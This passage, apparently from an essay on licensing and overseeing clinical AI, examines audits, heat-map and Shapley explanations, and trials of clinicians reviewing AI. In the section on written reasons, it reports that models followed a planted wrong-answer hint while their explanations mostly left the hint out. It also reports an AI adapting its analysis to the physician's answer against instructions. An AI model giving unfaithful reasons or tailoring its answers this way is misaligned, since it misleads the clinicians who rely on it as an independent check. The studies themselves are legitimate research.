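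The exams are the least informative step because, like the written cases in many AI studies, they do not test whether the AI can get the facts from a patient. The supervised period tests this directly, but its value depends on how many cases are reviewed. If reviewers found no serious error in 300 cases, the AI could still be making one in about every 100. The reviewers should also reach their own conclusions before they see the AI's, or the licence will rest on the kind of approval that Price distrusts. A clinic that has lost its physicians will need reviewers from elsewhere, who would probably work by video or from the records.

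The comparison with doctors fails for updates, because a developer can replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor changes slowly between licence renewals. Price describes a partial solution that the FDA already has for devices. A developer can submit a plan stating which changes it intends to make and how it will test them, then make those changes without a new application. A licence could include a similar plan and lapse if the developer went beyond it.

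The three authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department. Developers' fees would fund it, and its certificates would bind the states. Bergman would leave states to regulate matters such as supervision and insurance coverage. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, instead asserts the states' authority over the practice of medicine and forbids states to use the rules to protect human practitioners' incomes. Pearson, in *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional*, describes a compromise in which the FDA assesses products before sale, state medical boards supervise them afterwards, and health systems with AI expertise help introduce them.

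A single federal standard makes more sense for competence, since a model's medical knowledge is the same in every state. But its performance can vary between clinics, so a national certificate could not replace local checks. Bergman agrees and calls local validation "nonnegotiable".

### Who would pay, and who could do the work

The obvious objection is that institutions are not doing this checking now. The FDA's database of adverse events is the main national source of information about failures of AI devices. Price cites a study of its reports on these devices from 2010 to 2023, which found that 98% concerned five devices and that most described the fault only as a "malfunction". Clinicians and patients have no legal duty to report. If a tool misses a cancer and nobody connects the delayed diagnosis with the tool, the database will have no record of the error. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the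 algorithm*, finds an "accountability vacuum" inside hospitals, where it is often unclear who should validate, monitor or correct a system.

Money is part of the reason. Price cites a 2017 estimate that validating one kidney model and fitting it into a hospital's routine cost $90,000, compared with more than $215,000 for building it from scratch. At that rate, a hospital with 20 such models would spend $1.8 million before monitoring any of them. Insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring. Price suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes, could pay hospitals for using AI if they share data on how well it works.

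Auditing can still take much less time than having a clinician review every decision. If review takes three minutes a case, reviewing 1,000 decisions a month would take 50 hours. Auditing 50 of them would take 25 hours, even if the auditor spent ten times as long on each. Small hospitals save less time because they make fewer decisions but need to audit nearly as many cases as large hospitals to rule out the same error rate.

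Some hospitals lack the staff to check AI models. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* lists the tasks a health system must be able to do, including validating a model on site, reviewing drift and recalibrating the model when its risk estimates go wrong. The Regulatory Review reports Price's warning that hospitals without such staff leave the checking to their clinicians. Institutional checking would then fail where clinicians have the least time to do it themselves.

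Hospitals could gather evidence faster by sharing the work. The Coalition for Health AI has proposed a national network of laboratories to test and monitor models for everyone. If 100 hospitals each audited 50 decisions a month, they would reach 30,000 in six months, while a single hospital would need 50 years. But a pooled error rate can hide poor performance at one hospital. If the tool made serious errors in 2% of cases at one of 100 equally sized hospitals and none at the others, the overall rate would be 1 in 5,000. Such differences do occur, as with the pneumonia detector that learned features of one hospital's building. So shared laboratories can reject bad products and estimate rare risks, but each hospital still needs its own sample of a few hundred cases. A hospital that cannot check that many, by itself or with a larger partner, has no good basis for letting the AI decide alone,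 unless its patients would otherwise get no care.

### Whether auditors need explanations

An auditor can measure how often a tool is wrong from outcomes alone. She can count the cleared nodules that turned out to be cancers without knowing why the tool cleared them. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* similarly says that a heat map alone is not enough for users, who need to know a tool's intended population, its results in subgroups and its known ways of failing. It also recommends recording every disagreement between clinician and AI for later review. Those records would help an auditor decide where to look first, but she would still need the random sample because the records would miss errors that clinicians didn't notice.

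Explanations become more useful once the auditor has found a problem and wants to know its cause. If the tool has begun to miss cancers in scans from one machine, heat maps might suggest that it is responding to a label in the corner of the image. She can test this by covering the label on 500 scans and running the tool again. If its answers change, she has evidence that the label affects them, even if the heat maps are unreliable. She can also look for faults before launch, as the developers of the pneumonia models did when they found the asthma rule. An unreliable explanation can therefore help someone with time, many cases and access to the model to find a fault, even though it would be a poor reason to accept or reject a single flag.

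Patients may want someone to explain and reconsider the decision in their own case, which no audit does. Learning that the tool's error rate was below 1% doesn't help a woman whose cancer it missed. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to find out who answers for a decision, learn the reasons for it and ask a person to reconsider it. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, also calls for a right to contest an AI's recommendation. A hospital can offer reconsideration even if the AI cannot explain its decisions, because a doctor can examine the patient again and give reasons for the new decision. To do this, the hospital needs to keep enough doctors who can still do the work without the AI.

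## Do explanations help clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

The first premise of the argument for removing the clinician is that explanations do not help her catch the AI's errors. An explanation could be unfaithful, misrepresenting what produced the output, or it could be faithful and still not help her tell a wrong output from a right one. Ghassemi and colleagues judged in 2021 that such explanations offered false hope, and researchers have since tested both possibilities.

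### Inside a heat map

Grad-CAM is a widely used method for making heat maps. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) applied it to a network that checks chest X-rays for 14 findings. Grad-CAM works in four steps.

1. The network reduces an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels to a grid of 10 × 10 squares. For each square it produces 1,024 numbers, and each number measures how strongly one learned pattern appears there.
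2. The software takes one finding, such as pneumonia, and calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise if each pattern appeared slightly more strongly. This gives every pattern a weight.
3. In each square, the software multiplies the strength of each pattern by its weight and adds up the results. It sets negative totals to zero.
4. It stretches the grid back over the X-ray and colours the squares according to their totals.

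The map shows roughly where the network found evidence for pneumonia, but not what the evidence was, because the 1,024 patterns have no names. Chapagai and colleagues also point out that the map is the pneumonia score spread out over the image, so it isn't an independent check on that score. In networks of this design, the totals from all the squares, before the software removes the negative ones, add up to the score, apart from a constant and a change of scale. When the network wrongly gives an image a high score, some squares have high totals, so the map will have a bright patch just as it would for a real pneumonia.

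### Dividing up a risk score

When an AI makes a prediction from a patient's record, a common kind of explanation lists how much each finding contributed to the prediction. Many of these lists use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here they divide the predicted risk among the findings.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of sepsis from her lactate, a substance measured in the blood, and her heart rate.

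| Findings | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| High lactate alone | 30% |
| Fast heart rate alone | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

The patient has both findings, so the explanation has to divide the 50-point rise from 10% to 60% between them. If lactate comes first, it raises the risk by 20 points, from 10% to 30%. If it comes second, it raises the risk by 40 points, from 20% to 60%. Lactate gets the average, 30 points. Heart rate adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets 20.

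For any number of findings *n*, the credit for finding *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of findings that leaves out *i*. |*S*| is the number of findings in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the predicted risk when the model has only those findings. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the findings in *S* come before *i*. With two findings, there are two orders, and each has a share of one half. The second bracket is how much the predicted risk changes when finding *i* is added to the set.

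With 20 findings there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample of them. When a set leaves out a finding such as heart rate, the software usually substitutes values from other patients, and using different patients can change the credits.

Even exact credits leave out most of what a doctor wants to know. They do not show whether the model is right, because lactate would get 30 points whether the patient's true risk was 60% or 5%. They also do not show that lactate causes the risk. High lactate is often a result of severe infection, and lowering it would not cure the infection. The credits can also mislead a doctor about the model. If lactate were normal, the prediction would fall by 40 points, from 60% to 20%, but she might expect it to fall by only the 30 points credited to lactate. The fall is larger because the model treats the two findings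 together as worse than the sum of their separate effects.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) adds that such methods show which features influenced a prediction but not the associations a model has learned. A doctor using one of the pneumonia models would have found it odd that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, but the explanation would not have shown her that this was because patients with asthma had received good treatment.

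### Testing heat maps

One way to test whether a heat map is faithful is to cover parts of the image and see how much the model's answer changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They divided each chest X-ray into patches, usually 256, covered each one with grey in turn, and measured the change in the answer. Covering the brightest patches of a faithful heat map should change the answer most.

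The correlation between a region's brightness on the map and its importance to the answer was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17, for three versions of Google's medical model MedGemma and for the general model Qwen3-VL. On a second set of X-rays, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive. The maps gave almost no information about which regions affected the answers. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a weak positive correlation, but its map had little to explain because the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

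Two conventional chest X-ray classifiers did better. Their heat maps overlapped with radiologists' outlines of the disease more than shuffled maps did, which suggests that the test can detect a useful map. But the brightest point on one classifier's maps fell inside the outline in only 37.5% of cases.

How well a heat map method performs also depends on how it is tested. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared seven ways of making heat maps for breast MRI, and the ranking of the best two changed with the evaluation's design. A developer could therefore choose a test that favours its own heat maps.

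Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heat map can warn a clinician that a particular output is wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from one US centre and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' flags were false alarms. For each flag, they measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest and how far the network's score was above the threshold for a flag, which is a simple measure of its confidence. The table shows how well each measure separated correct flags from false ones for one of the networks. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

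| Test site | AUC, heat map | AUC, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training centre | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heat map helped predict the network's errors only in Hanoi, and even there the network's confidence predicted them better. Adding the heat map to an error detector built at the training centre never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. Maps that concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training centre but fewer in Hanoi.

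How much a heat map concentrates on the chest is a crude summary of the map, and a radiologist might notice something subtler. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps. But they showed that the maps for false flags were usually as anatomically plausible as the maps for correct ones, so a bright patch on the lung should not reassure a radiologist that the flag is correct.

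### Reasons that a language model writes down

Researchers can test a language model's written reasons by removing something the model cited and asking the question again. Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. When the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time, the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

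Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models. When they removed a clinical concept that a model had cited, the answer changed 23.3% of the time. In one case about a newborn, a model cited both facial abnormalities and a heart defect, but only removing the heart defect changed its answer.

These figures probably overstate how unfaithful the reasons are. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough, crackling sounds in the chest and a shadow on the X-ray would make the same diagnosis without the cough, yet the cough was one of her reasons. Removing one clue at a time cannot detect such a reason when the remaining clues are enough for the same answer. Bolla and colleagues call it a paradox that removing a cited concept changed the answer less often when the model had been right (21%) than when it had been wrong (40%).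 This may be because the questions that models get right contain more clues than are needed to answer them.

Another test by Afolabi and colleagues avoids this problem. They added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points, so the hint clearly influenced them. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it about as often as the others did.

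Real patient records often contain hints about the diagnosis. A referral letter may name a suspected disease, and old notes may repeat a mistaken diagnosis. If a model adopts the referring doctor's guess and then justifies it with the patient's symptoms, the next doctor may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests and may behave differently. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also notes that the test by Afolabi and colleagues covered only multiple-choice questions, and that medicine still lacks a version for open-ended diagnosis. But it points out that any model can give correct and complete reasons that did not produce its answer. Nobody can tell whether this has happened by reading the reasons.

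### The Jabbour trial

The best-known experiment on whether explanations help clinicians is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause in each case.

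The clinicians first worked on two cases without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six cases with an AI's predictions. The AI was reasonably accurate in three of these, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction.

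| AI model | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models did far more harm than the accurate ones did good, and heat maps reduced that harm by only 2.3 points. This difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is still possible, but the trial shows that heat maps do not fully protect clinicians from a biased model.

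Unfaithful heat maps do not seem to explain this result. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for the biased models explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician could have seen from the maps that the AI was relying on bone when it should have used the lungs. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Perhaps the clinicians saw the highlighted bone but did not know what to conclude from it.

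### Experiments since then

Later results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI. Thirteen, including the Jabbour trial, measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The reviewers counted almost anything meant to clarify an AI's advice as an explanation, so the studies tested quite different things. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings.

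*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more encouraging experiments. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 images of moles and melanomas, first with only an AI's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. The explanation named features that dermatologists themselves use to recognise melanoma and marked where they appeared in the image. With the explanation, the average of the dermatologists' sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

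The dermatologists saw the same images in both rounds, and the explanations always came in the second, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images twice. The result still suggests that explanations work better when they use the clinician's own concepts. By comparison, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not significant.

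Explanations can improve overall accuracy without helping people catch more of the AI's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts a response as appropriate if someone follows correct advice or overrides wrong advice, and reports that written explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. The gain came from people accepting correct advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

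Suppose, for example, that a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Without explanations, a doctor wrongly rejects 90 of its correct outputs and corrects 40 of its 100 errors, so 150 of her final decisions are wrong. With explanations, she rejects only 45 correct outputs and corrects 38 errors, so 107 are wrong. Her accuracy rises from 85% to 89.3%, although she catches slightly fewer of the tool's mistakes. Researchers testing the premise therefore have to report results separately for cases where the AI is wrong.

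Explanations can make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, as they did in three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. Experience seems to offer some protection. Lack and colleagues describe an experiment on skin disease in which explanations, including some written by a language model, increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice.

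*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes exceptions in an experiment with radiology reports. Some people who had been wrong on their own reached the right answer after seeing the explanation for an AI prediction that was also wrong. The explanation may have made them reconsider their own judgement, which the prediction alone would not have done.

### Trust and confidence

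Many studies measure how much clinicians trust the AI, or how confident they are in their decisions, but neither is a good substitute for measuring accuracy. In an earlier experiment by the same dermatology group, explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the AI without significantly improving their diagnoses. Jackson and colleagues cite another study in which the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

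More trust is not always desirable either. Of ten studies in the review that measured attitudes, four found that explanations increased trust, three that they reduced it and three that they had no effect. In two studies, trust fell when the AI's advice was wrong and came with an explanation, and a hospital would want trust to fall in that case. Only five of the 45 studies measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together, so it is often unclear why an explanation helped or failed. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they like a tool's explanations will learn very little about whether the explanations help them catch more errors.

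### When people read the explanation

An explanation can only help someone who reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked lay people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it.

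That instruction was in an easy case where the AI agreed with the participants' first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Clinicians may also skip explanations when the AI agrees with them. One clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, said they might open an explanation if the AI's risk estimate differed from their own impression, but probably not if the two matched. The dermatologists in the melanoma study also examined the screen more closely when they disagreed with the AI.

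This is a sensible way to save time, but a clinician who makes the same mistake as the AI has no reason to look at the explanation that might have exposed it. Explanations are therefore most likely to help in disputes like the one over the thyroid nodule, where the endocrinologist already suspects the tool is wrong.

### Designs that may work better

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance on AI into two groups. Some help people judge how reliable the AI is, by giving explanations or stating how certain it is. Others make people consider the evidence themselves.

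An AI's stated confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that the AI is right in about 80% of the cases where its stated confidence is 80%. Even without perfect calibration, confidence can sort good outputs from bad ones. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's flags were false. The share was 42.1% among the half with the highest confidence, compared with 50.3% among the half with the most concentrated heat maps. Software can also escalate cases based on confidence.

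But 42.1% is still a lot of false alarms, and a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that showed clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, seeing this improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the certainty shown was high. Thresholds also need to be adjusted locally. With thresholds chosen at the training centre, one of the networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs there but only 0.8% at Stanford.

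A doctor can check cited evidence without knowing how the model works. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and shows the passages it drew on. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, saw CORA's answers, judged whether each passage supported them, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

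The citations were informative. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated the passages found at least one that supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But they also made some of its errors more convincing:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | None seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
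| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when the citations looked weak, but most of them gave up a correct answer when a citation looked good. The misleading citation was typically a passage about the right disease or drug that did not contain the fact needed to settle the question.

The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who were already inclined to accept the answer may have rated its passages more favorably, so the citations may not have caused all the difference. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show whether citations help or harm on balance. The researchers suggest that future systems should warn users when they find only weak evidence and indicate whether a source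 proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

Another approach is to ask clinicians for their judgement before showing them the AI's. Spillner and colleagues summarise an experiment in which this and similar designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less. In another experiment, asking for people's judgement first improved the joint performance of people and AI. Neither experiment appears to have tested clinicians at work, and the one medical study of the question in Jackson and colleagues' review found that performance was better when the AI's advice came first.

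The physicians in the CORA study had also committed to an answer beforehand, and many still abandoned correct ones. So asking clinicians for their answer first does little to protect them against a persuasive error. It is still useful, because a hospital needs clinicians' independent readings to measure how often the tool is right when it disagrees with them. That figure would probably help the endocrinologist more than a heat map.

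### How far the premise holds

The case against relying on explanations to catch the AI's mistakes is strongest for heat maps. They are a poor warning of error, and in the Jabbour trial they helped clinicians little even when they highlighted the wrong part of the image. The case also holds for a language model's written reasons if a doctor reads them as a report of how the model reached its answer. Those reasons may still help her if she checks them against the scan or the record, but a plausible claim can mislead her even then.

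Explanations based on clinical features seem to make dermatologists somewhat more accurate overall, but this does not show that they help dermatologists catch the AI's errors. Few of these experiments have tested interpretable models. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review used traditional machine learning, the family to which most interpretable models belong. The explanations these models give are faithful by design, but developers noticed the asthma rule, and nobody has shown that a busy clinician would notice such a rule while treating a patient.

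Clinicians can also catch errors without good explanations. The physicians who used CORA kept their correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where it gave them a wrong one, including 23 of the 25 where its citations did not convince them. They had already worked out their own answers, so they could compare the AI's answers with them.

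## Does a clinician's review make AI decisions more accurate?

Clinicians catch some of an AI's errors even without a good explanation, as the physicians who used CORA did, but they also reject some of its correct outputs. The second premise of the argument for removing the clinician is that review by someone who cannot catch errors does not improve decisions and may worsen them. To test this premise, we need to compare the errors a reviewer removes with the errors she adds.

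### A model of review

As before, *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong. After her review, the remaining errors are the ones she missed and the ones she introduced:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review helps only if this is lower than *e*, which rearranges to

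*e* > *w*/(*c* + *w*)

This is the same condition that Emanuel's example of a 99.9% accurate AI failed, written to show how often an AI must be wrong before review is worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, she would have these effects on a weaker and a stronger AI:

| | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
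|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors she corrects | 200 | 40 |
| Errors she introduces | 95 | 99 |
| Errors after review | 395 (3.95%) | 159 (1.59%) |

At an AI error rate of about 2.4%, the reviewer corrects as many errors as she introduces. She is equally careful in both columns and introduces about the same number of errors in each, but the stronger AI makes far fewer errors for her to correct.

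A reviewer whose automation bias leads them to approve everything wastes time but leaves the error rate at *e*, the AI's own rate. Only wrongful overrides can raise it. Automation bias can still harm patients if the AI is less accurate than the clinician would have been without the AI.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the 40 errors corrected in the last column are missed cancers and the 99 new ones are needless biopsies. Review then raises the error rate but still helps patients overall if a missed cancer is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a needless biopsy. Conversely, a reviewer who dismisses many false alarms and a few true ones may improve accuracy while causing more deaths.

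*c* and *w* are fixed in the model, but they probably change with the AI. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If the reviewer in the example corrected only 10% of errors instead of 40% because the AI was better, the break-even point would rise from 2.4% to about 9%.

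### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, covers 106 experiments from many fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

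*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports two opposite results that the average hides. The combination beat people by 0.46 where they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. The model of review would predict this if *c* and *w* were similar across tasks, since a more accurate AI gives people fewer errors to correct.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes the same researchers' automated review of experiments with generative AI, which covered 420 papers by October 2026. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, so the problem remained with newer systems. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task.

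Results varied greatly between experiments, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small checks by people, so we can learn little from the averages about any one medical task. There is also much less evidence about removing the human than about adding the AI, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies offers more direct evidence. It found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone, or than the better of the two working separately, according to Medical Economics. This supports the claim that clinicians do not improve the AI's results on average, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they make those results worse. In a smaller body of research on language models, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues,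 2026) also found that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone.

According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the review of 52 studies also found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI worked first and handed the result to the other. Many hospitals use the second arrangement when they ask a clinician to approve finished AI output.

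### Diagnosing written cases

Two randomised trials gave physicians the same set of difficult written cases and graded their reasoning on the same scale. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the first, by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked with their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the second, in which 70 physicians used a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs and commented on the differences.

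| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician's opinion first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

In the first trial, access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to physicians' performance, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians who used it. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test these explanations. A physician who never gave the model the whole case was not meaningfully reviewing its diagnosis, so the gap is poor evidence about whether review improves accuracy.

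When Everett and colleagues had physicians paste the whole case into the AI, the physicians scored nearly as well as the AI alone. Among physicians who answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI clearly helped the physicians, but there is no sign that adding a physician made the AI's answers more accurate. The AI alone still had the highest score (90%, according to the paper's abstract), though the difference was not significant.

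The researchers also noticed a flaw in their study design. They had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but judging from the transcripts, it did not always do so. The simplest remedy is to withhold the physician's answer until the AI has finished its analysis, because an AI that adapts its answer to the physician's is a poor check on it.

AI made a much bigger difference in a trial reported by the Pakistani university LUMS. Fifty-eight physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources. The training may have helped, but these physicians also had far more room to improve than the Americans did. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in all three trials, and they would probably help physicians more and leave them fewer errors to correct.

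A clinician reviewing an AI's diagnosis of a written case is at a disadvantage because the AI has all the information she has. She can still improve accuracy if her mistakes differ from the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that people and AI make systematically different mistakes, and that groups made up of several people and several AIs diagnosed written cases most reliably.

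Those differences are useful only if the AI and the clinician judge each case independently and there is a good way to settle disagreements. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases and a clinician in 20%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 26% of cases, and the AI is right in about 70% of those. If the clinician's answer is always final, the error rate is 20%, double the AI's rate alone. If a third reader settles the disagreements and is right 90% of the time, the error rate is 4.6%. The real gain would be smaller, because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone. The hospital would also need a third opinion on about a quarter of its patients.

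### The 461 virtual visits

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) is the study of online urgent care at Cedars-Sinai in which the AI's recommendations were rated higher than the physicians' decisions. It used real patients, and its ratings can be used to estimate *c* and *w*. In the table, "optimal" and "reasonable" decisions count as acceptable, and "inadequate" and "potentially harmful" ones count as errors.

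| | Physician acceptable | Physician in error |
|---|---|---|
| AI acceptable | 70.9% | 15.2% |
| AI in error | 8.3% | 5.4% |

If each physician's decision counts as a review of the AI's recommendation, the physicians corrected about 60% of its errors and replaced about 18% of its acceptable recommendations with worse ones. At those rates, review would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than about 23% of cases. The AI was wrong in about 14% of cases, and the physicians were wrong in about 21%.

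However, these physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, so many of the apparent overrides could have come from physicians who never saw them. Physicians who had to approve or change each recommendation would probably override the AI less than 18% of the time.

The ratings are also open to question. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and staff of K Health, which makes the AI and paid for the study, took part in the rating. As Sensible Medicine points out, more than half of the visits where the AI and physician differed needed a third rater because the first two disagreed widely. Raters read transcripts of the video visits, so they could not see what the physician saw, and nobody followed up with the patients.

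The AI also withheld its recommendations in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records because it was not confident enough. One reader of Sensible Medicine comments that any doctor's record would look excellent without her most uncertain cases. This is a fair objection to the headline that AI beats doctors. But a hospital considering letting the AI act alone would want it to hand over such cases, and the results show how well it did on the rest.

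In the study, physicians did better mostly when they had information that the AI lacked. Some patients changed their story between the chat and the video call, and sometimes the camera showed something that did not fit the chat, such as bleeding on the white of the eye or thrush in the mouth. Physicians also did better when the AI would have sent someone to an emergency department unnecessarily. The AI did better when physicians skipped a test, departed from guidelines or failed to send a patient for examination in person. For urinary symptoms, raters preferred the AI in 40.8% of cases and the physician in 9.2%. For vaginal symptoms, they preferred each equally often. Review could therefore improve decisions for some complaints and worsen them for others.

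### Better notes in Kenya, but not clearly healthier patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the Kenyan trial that Ranji cites as evidence against AI-alone care. The trial took place in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three-year diplomas see most patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without an AI that read their notes during the consultation and raised a red alert when it classified something as incorrect or harmful. The AI checked the clinicians' work, and they were free to ignore it.

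Experts who reviewed a sample of the notes rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI. Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of those whose officer had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimated failure rate was slightly lower with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

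The alerts provide unusually direct evidence of clinicians wrongly overriding AI advice in ordinary care. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified. Since the advice was rarely bad, most of the unjustified responses must have involved ignoring good advice or following only part of it.

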